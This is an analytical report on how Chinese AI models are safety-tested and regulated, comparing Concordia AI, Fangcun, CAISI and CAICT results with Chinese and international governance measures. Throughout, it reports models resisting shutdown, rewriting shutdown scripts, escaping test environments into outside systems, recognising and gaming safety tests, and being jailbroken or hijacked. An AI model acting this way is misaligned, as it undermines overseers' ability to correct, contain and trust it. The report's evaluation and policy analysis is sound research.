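V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed models and the best open-weight models in all five areas. These results would put it in the lightest tier of the release policy that DeepSeek published a week later. Concordia AI's main worries were cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and it might give people specialist knowledge they would otherwise lack.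 It also knew a lot of chemistry, though other models did better. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It was also much more likely than that version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but was still clearly behind the other models.

V4 Pro did worst against jailbreaks. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

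### Two shutdown tests

Guardrails reduced V4 Pro's resistance to being shut down from 40% of relevant cases to 12%.

The tests that the press reported in October were separate. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran these 34 evaluations on a different DeepSeek model without funding from the company, according to AsiaOne.

| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
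|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro, August version | V4.1 Flash, October version |
| Results published | 26 November 2026 | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek paid | Yes | No |
| Access | Online, with and without guardrails | DeepSeek's public online service for programmers |
| Resisted shutdown | 40% without guardrails, 12% with them | 39% after a warning of shutdown, 2% when told to allow it |

The 40% and 39% come from different models under different conditions, so their similarity is probably a coincidence.

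Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, had already found this problem in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80% on the same measure.

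A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it treats the situation as a story in which nothing is at stake. The true shutdown rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones. If DeepSeek's newer models recognise more tests than its older ones did, that may also explain some of their apparent improvement. The same caution applies to American models, which recognised tests first.

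### What the American government found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its evaluations differ a good deal in what they cover:

| Published | Chinese models | American models for comparison | Tests of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
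| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 | No |
| Early July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 for comparison | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | Yes |
| Late July 2026 | Kimi K3, with GLM-5.2 for comparison | Several models with strong hacking ability | Hacking only |

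The oldest of these, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported the most striking numbers. It found that R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, an attack known as agent hijacking. People still quote these figures, but DeepSeek has since replaced all three models it tested.

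CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published about three weeks after Zhipu released the model's weights on 16 June, is a better guide to 2026. CAISI called the results mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved developing working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

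GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, where none of 31 publicly available attacks worked on it. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. Less than a year earlier, CAISI had described hijacking as a severe weakness of DeepSeek's models. The two evaluations show that a Chinese open-weight model need not be easy to hijack, but they don't prove that Chinese developers in general improved, because they covered different companies.

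In the newest evaluation, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

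On another benchmark, the best American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 did so in none. K3's lack of effective safeguards was therefore less dangerous than it would have been in a model as capable as the best American ones. Such a lack matters more with each new version. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its later K3.1 Pro, possibly in response to the evaluation or to the American hacking accidents of that summer.

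### Downloaded models and older models

For the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It tested the American models through their online services, with the developers' filters switched on. CAISI discloses this difference and warns that tests of Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own online services might give different results.

This is a reasonable way to measure danger, because a criminal can avoid Zhipu's filters by downloading GLM-5.2 but can't download Claude. If anything, the method makes GLM-5.2 look too safe, because CAISI tried to get around its refusals only with prompts, and someone who controls the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

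The same method is a poor way to compare how much work developers have done, because the results include Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters but leave out any on Zhipu's online service. Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro suggest that the effect could be large, since guardrails made a difference of up to 47.3 points in those tests. To compare the companies' efforts, a tester would need to run both countries' models with filters and again without them.

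The 2025 evaluation came a little closer to this because it included gpt-oss, an American model that anyone can download. But NIST's summary gives one combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so readers can't see how gpt-oss did on its own.

The lag between Chinese and American models also complicates the comparisons. CAISI (2026) estimated that the April version of V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall gap at about six months. An American model from eight months earlier would also have had older safeguards.

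However, a difference in ability probably doesn't explain GLM-5.2's poor biology results. The American models in CAISI's safeguard and security tests included Opus 4.6, which was about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2, yet it had stronger protections, partly because of Anthropic's filters.

### Both countries on one scale

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids some of these problems by repeatedly testing American and Chinese models on the same benchmarks. The first version appeared in late 2025 and covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform scores each model's dangerous abilities and safety separately, and gives a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

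*10 key insights*, a summary of the first results, sorts families of models by how their risk changed over the previous year. The risk from OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early on and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The biology risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The family whose loss-of-control risk rose sharply was xAI's Grok, which is American.

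These results don't split neatly by country. They resemble the safety grades that the Future of Life Institute gave companies in 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead and xAI ranked alongside the Chinese developers. The platform also tested models against 31 kinds of jailbreak. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80, and Google's models did not, although Google is far richer than Anthropic.

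In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The main finding of its August update was that the risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Models became much more capable in the first half of 2026, and a more capable model with the same safeguards can do more harm, so the indices could have risen without developers becoming less careful.

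Even well-funded American developers get quite different results. Gray Swan, an American company, scores 54 models on how often a single attempt gets past their protections against chemical weapons. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A Chinese model could plausibly match one but not the other.

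### China's own tests of coding models

CAICT, the state-affiliated institute behind the domestic safety commitments, tested 15 open Chinese models that write computer code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as high for two, medium for nine, low for three and controllable for one.

The rates behind those ratings appeared in November 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

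CAICT tested no American models for comparison, so we can't tell from these rates whether Chinese models were worse. The ratings also combine different problems, since a model could lose marks for writing faulty code as well as for helping an attacker. The models are also at least 16 months old. Still, an institute close to the government had found serious weaknesses in models from leading Chinese developers by the summer of 2025, which makes it harder for those companies to claim they didn't know about them.

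CAICT opened another round of tests in 2026. ChinAI reports that companies could register to have their models assessed in June and July and would receive certificates afterwards. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, so good results from this round would be weak evidence about the developers that didn't take part. CAICT says Chinese tests tend to focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious use.

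### What the testers stand to gain

Each of these testers has a reason to lean one way. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, which also helped write the red lines DeepSeek uses and would presumably like other developers to hire it. But Concordia published the 40% shutdown figure and the drop of up to 65 points under jailbreaks, which a tester trying to please its customer would be unlikely to do. Fangcun, which had no contract to protect, reached a broadly similar conclusion about another DeepSeek model, finding that it had improved but still had serious gaps.

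CAISI has an interest in results that are unfavorable to Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the US government told CAISI to study Chinese models, and NIST describes CAISI as key to advancing American leadership in AI. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is also the American industry's main contact in the government. Even so, it has reported some results that help Chinese companies. It found that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

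The assessments CAISI doesn't publish may be a bigger problem. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why CAISI had lost two leaders since April and why officials had reportedly blocked it from publishing some model assessments. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda in Chinese models. As a political opponent, he has a motive to make the administration look bad, and the allegations rest on press reports. If they are true, readers are seeing only the evaluations that officials were willing to release.

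CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes China's technology industry, and it needs companies to volunteer for its tests. That gives it a reason to be lenient, which probably explains the anonymous results better than it does the high-risk ratings. Findings that go against a tester's interests deserve the most weight. These include CAICT's and Concordia AI's findings that Chinese models are easy to misuse, and CAISI's finding that one Chinese model resisted hijacking fairly well.

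### From test results to spending

A poor test result is only indirect evidence that a developer spent little on safety. Suppose Heron AI, the invented developer in Chengdu, spends a tenth of its budget on filters for its online service and then publishes the model's weights. A tester who downloads the model will test it without those filters. If Heron had spent the same money on training the model to refuse harmful requests, the tester would see a safer model.

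Developers can also spend a lot on risks that a tester doesn't measure. Chinese companies have to keep political content within the law, and a model that does this perfectly may still answer too many questions about dangerous viruses. A low refusal rate in biology might be deliberate, because a model that refuses too much irritates doctors and students. The company would then be giving up less revenue for safety, which is a kind of low spending, but it could still have a safety team.

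Some safety improvements cost almost nothing. In Fangcun's test, explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown cut shutdown failures from 39% to 2%. A company could add such an instruction to its products in an afternoon and look much safer on that test. A company that spent months on a harder problem, such as jailbreaks, might improve its score by only a few points.

Good test results can be evidence of safety work that a developer hasn't published. CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. The model's resistance to hijacking suggests that Zhipu did some safety work anyway, although more capable models may also be better at noticing attempts to trick them. Comparing two versions of one model on the same tests is more informative. V4 Pro became substantially safer between April and August, and DeepSeek probably needed staff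 time and computing power to achieve that.

DeepSeek's decision to commission Concordia AI is more direct evidence of safety spending, because the company paid a fee for the test. It also let Concordia publish embarrassing results that competitors and customers could read, when it could have bought a private report or insisted on a veto. This puts DeepSeek at the fourth level of evidence, a cost borne, though the fee was probably tiny compared with the cost of developing the model. CAISI's and Fangcun's tests don't count in the same way, because DeepSeek didn't choose or pay for them.

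The leading American developers have gone further, with outside tests before release and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators inside the company. Concordia AI tested the model through an online connection, without access to its inner workings, and published its findings about 15 weeks after the date in the model's name. DeepSeek therefore didn't have to delay the August version to wait for the results. It would give up more if it commissioned a test of its next model and held back the weights until the testers finished.

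## What does the Chinese government require, and who does its testing?

Paying Concordia AI for a test was optional for DeepSeek, but every public chatbot in China must pass a separate test. The government can block a chatbot's release until its developer satisfies the CAC, so it can clearly impose costs on developers beforehand. It has used this power mainly to control what chatbots say. Its concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear mostly in advisory documents. CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, doesn't appear to test models itself.

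### The test before a chatbot opens

Since August 2023, a company has had to register a generative AI service before offering it to the public in mainland China, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers almost every general chatbot. The company sends its documents and test results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can test the model with its own questions before passing the application to the national office.

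The tests follow a standard by TC260 (in full, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity), the main Chinese body that writes standards for AI safety. Under the version of February 2024, a developer needs three banks of questions:

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on 31 kinds of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
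| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last bank stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses to discuss Chinese history or politics at all. A national standard in effect since November 2025 takes much the same approach.

There is no official figure for how long registration takes. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time, that the company had to guess why, and that the process took months. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, more than five months later, although part of the wait was because officials were still writing the rules. Baidu's wait was several times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, but Baidu could keep training its models and serving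 invited users in the meantime, whereas Anthropic's delay holds up training.

So Chinese companies accept long and expensive delays when their government insists, but most of that spending is not on safety in the sense that matters here. Of the 31 risks, eight come under core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, seven concern people's rights, including privacy, and two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive services. None is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

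A question about nerve agents might still get into the question bank under terrorism, which is one of the eight, but the pass mark means it would hardly affect the result. If Heron AI, the invented developer in Chengdu, draws 1,000 questions and 20 of them are about weapons, its model could give a dangerous answer to all 20 and still score 98%. An average is a poor test for this kind of danger anyway, because a single working recipe for a weapon can do more harm than many rude replies.

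The 2024 standard does tell developers to pay attention to the more extreme dangers: models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

### Binding rules and advice

Chinese law is most detailed on political content, fraud and personal data. Since September 2025, for example, companies have had to label AI-generated content, which makes it harder to pass off a fake video as real. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors.

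The measures that come closest to frontier risks are mostly vaguer or merely advisory:

| Measure | Status | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Open weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services (2023) | Binding | No specific test | Not covered unless someone runs a public service on them | Not covered |
| Ethics review of research (2023) | Binding | Covers some highly autonomous systems | Covered only as research | Covers some development projects |
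| AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding, but the duties fall on the state | General promise of risk monitoring | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Advisory | Names cyberattacks and loss of control | Names the loss of safeguards as a risk | Includes guidance for model developers |
| Registration of technology exports (October 2026) | Binding | The draft list includes AI technology for malicious code | Covers some releases, with easy approval planned | Not covered |

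The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its new article, the state will support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't require developers to do anything, including test for biological weapons risks, but it gives regulators a firmer basis for writing such requirements.

The ethics review rules go further, because a company might need approval even for a system that nobody outside it will ever use. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive matters must set up a review committee, which examines projects before they start and generally has 30 days to decide. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks, and models that could mobilise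 public opinion. But the company appoints the first committee itself, and the rules don't list tests of whether a model can help with hacking or weapons, or any level of ability at which work must stop.

The Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule explicitly addressed frontier risks. The October export rules come closest so far to being an exception.

China may introduce broader rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from November, describes plans for legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and for safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The press called the plan one of the most comprehensive attempts to deal with AI that escapes human control, and said it would probably affect companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The reports gave no text or date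 for the rules, so for now the plan is only a statement of intent.

In spring 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that two influential groups of legal scholars had also begun to emphasise extreme risks in the proposals they were drafting for a general AI law. A proposal from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess their models for catastrophic risks and to take technical measures against them. The newsletter said it was unclear whether such a law would ever pass.

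### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the advisory document that deals most directly with frontier risks. The committee has revised it every September since it first appeared, with the CAC overseeing the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

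TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, described it as helpful but non-binding guidance. Version 2.0 added principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that Version 2.0 also showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, both of which matter to Western safety researchers.

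TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further still. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people might fail to predict or control the speed and direction of this progress. Its list of risks includes models that get around safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It also covers cyberattacks, both by criminals who use AI and by AI agents that decide on their own to attack while pursuing a legitimate task.

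One passage in TC260's text describes models that rewrote their shutdown scripts, and others that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the second case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model in July, two months before TC260 published the text. Chinese standards writers therefore seem to follow American accidents closely, so Western disclosure could lead to more Chinese safety work without any bargain between the two sides.

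The framework is also an industrial policy document. It calls innovation the "first priority", though it makes preventing risks the starting point and the goal. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision with some room for mistakes. It also accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to hold back others' development. The American government has been just as open about wanting to win.

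The framework is only advisory, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). TC260's chatbot standard was also formally optional, but it became hard to avoid once the CAC used it to judge registrations.

The chatbot standard sets the number of test questions and how many wrong answers are allowed, and the CAC checks the results before launch. No comparable procedure exists to test for deception or self-improvement, which the framework warns about. Two years after the framework's first version, the government still does not require a test for either danger before registration. The framework therefore mostly describes what officials consider dangerous and gives developers some advice.

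### Open weights and models kept in-house

The registration rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. If a Chinese model broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did, its developer would not have needed to register the model before the test, but might have broken other laws, such as those against hacking.

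The registration rules apply to public services, so they don't directly cover publishing a model's weights either. A company that builds a Chinese chatbot on downloaded weights has its own duties under them, but a user in Brazil or Germany who runs the same model doesn't. The main developers usually also run a public chatbot, which they must test. But they test it with its filters in place, so officials learn little about what the weights can do without those filters.

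Officials understand the problem. Version 3.0 of the framework warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit their safety mechanisms. In a paper summarised in AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University say open models don't urgently need regulation yet. But they also say China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks, and they propose a permanent centre that would sort open models into three groups by their ability and how widely they could spread.

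The government took a step towards controlling model weights on 16 October 2026. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an order by the commerce and science ministries, proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls are still a draft, but companies must already register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, giving the recipient, country, purpose and expected price.

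Part of the official reason is safety. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the ministries want to ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and to restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software flaws. A commerce ministry spokesperson said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure or government systems, and it could endanger China and the rest of humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. This is one of the few binding Chinese measures aimed at the same danger as Western developers' hacking tests.

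The order will probably cost developers of open models very little, though. It excludes technology that is already public, including published weights. For new open releases, the ministries plan to grant a licence automatically, almost as soon as a company applies. ChinaTechNews reports in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) that by 22 October, six days after the order, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Foreigners can also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without an export licence for the model.

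Registration also requires no information about safety tests, so officials learn where a technology is going but not how dangerous it is. A country might want such a system purely to protect its industry, which would explain why the same order covers solar panels. But if Beijing ever wanted to keep a dangerous model's weights in China, the export rules now allow it to refuse a licence.

The Chinese government has strong reasons not to block the release of open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China can't accumulate chips as the United States does, so it releases models and benefits when developers around the world improve them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in January 2025, yet the open releases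 have continued. A refusal to license a strong model because of its hacking ability would therefore be among the best possible evidence that Beijing will give up these benefits for safety, but no such refusal is publicly known.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace, a think tank for the CAC, described the system behind Framework 3.0 as combining company self-assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

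Every registered chatbot has guardrails, but three years after registration began, an official admitted that China still lacked routine expert testing of them.

Several state bodies could do more of this testing. CAICT has the most experience. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, having published results only on hallucinations and coding models in the previous year. ChinAI had noticed the benchmark narrowing in 2025, when questions about power-seeking disappeared from the updates. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects, so it is too early to say that it tests for all of them. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that the authorities had also begun work on a state-led benchmark for large models. This benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations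 (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

Shanghai AI Laboratory does the work most similar to that of Western safety institutes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the laboratory's assessment of frontier risks in February. According to AI Frontiers, its researchers used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, in 2025. This makes their methods easier for foreigners to check. But the laboratory's findings have no legal effect, and a developer can release a model regardless of the results.

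The authorities can move fast when a danger is visible to the public. OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China early in 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity response team followed in mid-March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using the program safely, which went viral. TC260 also drafted guidance on installing and running it. The agencies did all this within a few months, but they issued only warnings and advice, which did not require Chinese developers to withhold anything.

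TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March 2026. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the cybersecurity response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the state's centre for evaluating information security. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents, guardrails and ways to measure how well a company manages safety. The CAC could use these standards to test more than content.

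### What CnAISDA is

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes that test frontier models in Britain and the United States. Eight organisations founded it: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last two belong to the industry ministry.

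CnAISDA is centered at Tsinghua University. Its address and phone number are both there (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Its most prominent figures are two Tsinghua deans, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xue advises China's cabinet.

CnAISDA says that its role is to represent China in dialogue with AI safety institutes abroad. Ten governments, including those of the United States and Britain, held the first meeting of their international network of safety institutes in November 2024. China was not a member, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because it had no such institute. Three months later, CnAISDA launched at the Paris summit with a website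 only in English.

CnAISDA's members are free to carry on with their own work, and its Chinese name translates as a research network rather than an association. Singer and colleagues think this structure let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions. It also meant that nobody had to give CnAISDA many resources, and in 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs it, but there is no sign of a law that lets it demand access to a model.

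At its main known event of 2026, CnAISDA presented its members' technical work to foreign guests. The event was a closed-door evening workshop on frontier safety and critical infrastructure, held on 18 July during the World AI Conference in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a way to grade companies' safety work. The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards.

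### Testing before release in three capitals

If a developer were about to release a model that might help someone make a virus, could the national safety institute test it first? Would anything happen if the model failed?

In Britain, the AI Security Institute can test a model if the developer agrees, as several leading American developers have. It can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, but companies do act on its findings. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had strengthened its safeguards after the institute and CAISI reported weaknesses in the company's products.

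CAISI also depends on developers' cooperation and can't block anything itself. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, so an American developer would have reason to take a bad result from CAISI seriously.

CnAISDA can neither test models nor impose requirements on developers. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would take on testing, and its 2026 workshop doesn't suggest that this has changed. A Chinese developer could take its model to CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory for testing, but would be free to ignore the findings.

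The CAC, however, has more formal power over a public launch than either Western institute, so comparing only the three institutes would be misleading. It can test a chatbot before launch and refuse to register it, whereas the British and American institutes are capable testers with little legal power over releases. But the CAC doesn't require tests for the most serious dangers. Beijing could match Western testing without creating a new agency by making a frontier test at CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory a condition of registration. That would still not cover models that a company publishes only as weights or keeps for its own staff.

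### Serious intent or a diplomatic front

There is a good case that CnAISDA is mainly for show. The Communist Party's leadership called in July 2024 for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected an institute that would test models. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA is closer to a platform for international engagement. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports it mainly to take part in global discussions. DeepSeek was not among the companies that backed CAICT's safety commitments when they reappeared under CnAISDA's name in July 2025. Geopolitechs expects the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted, to replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy.

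The case that the government is serious rests on the people in CnAISDA, since a government that wanted only a front could have picked people who would cause it less trouble. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and concluded that CnAISDA's experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. Some Chinese scientists began raising these worries in the late 2010s, well before there was any diplomatic advantage in it. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity, which goes beyond anything in the domestic commitments. Several members also run real tests.

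These readings are compatible. The government may want a role in international AI talks while the experts want safer AI, and CnAISDA serves both aims while requiring little from either group. But a network with no budget is weak evidence that Beijing will pay for safety, however sincere the network's members are. To be more than a statement, CnAISDA would need something like a paid testing staff or the right to examine models before release.

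Two of CnAISDA's listed leaders can probably achieve more at TC260 than at CnAISDA, because the CAC already uses TC260's standards to decide which chatbots may launch. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's new working group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its vice-chairs. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks.

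## What have scientific dialogues and government talks produced?

Since 2023, senior Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on several red lines, which are things no AI system should be able to do. In September 2026, their governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. A Chinese developer has since included the scientists' red lines in its release policy, but there is no public sign that a developer on either side has paid for safety because of an agreement between governments.

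### What the scientists asked for

The main meetings of this kind, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Two of the four conveners, Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University. The others were Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The participants sign each statement as individuals, so it doesn't bind their employers.

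| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of highly capable models, red lines that trigger an immediate shutdown, and a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific red lines, and again at least a third of research spending for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, proof from developers that their models stay within red lines, and international funds for research on safety and verification |
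| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design |

Under the Beijing red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to mislead its makers about whether it might do any of these things.

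OpenAI's Astra seems to have come closest to the scientists' proposed line on cyberattacks. OpenAI restricted its work on the model under its own policy, and neither government has publicly treated Astra as a breach of any of the scientists' proposals.

The request for a third of research spending is the most relevant to whether the two sides' spending matches. A fixed share adjusts for a company's size, but a company could reach its third by relabelling existing work as safety research. For example, it could count training a model to follow instructions reliably, which makes the model safer but also a better product. No major developer in either country is known to have adopted the target, and without published figures outsiders can't tell how far any of them falls short.

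The statement from the fourth meeting, in Shanghai, was more urgent than the earlier ones. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that the previous statements described the dangers as largely in the future. The Shanghai statement says some systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

### From red lines to a company policy

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their risk framework in the same week as the Shanghai statement. Researchers from the laboratory and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement. The framework's red lines and early-warning signs match four of the five Beijing red lines, all except the one on seeking power. DeepSeek used the framework's second version for the red lines in its December 2026 policy.

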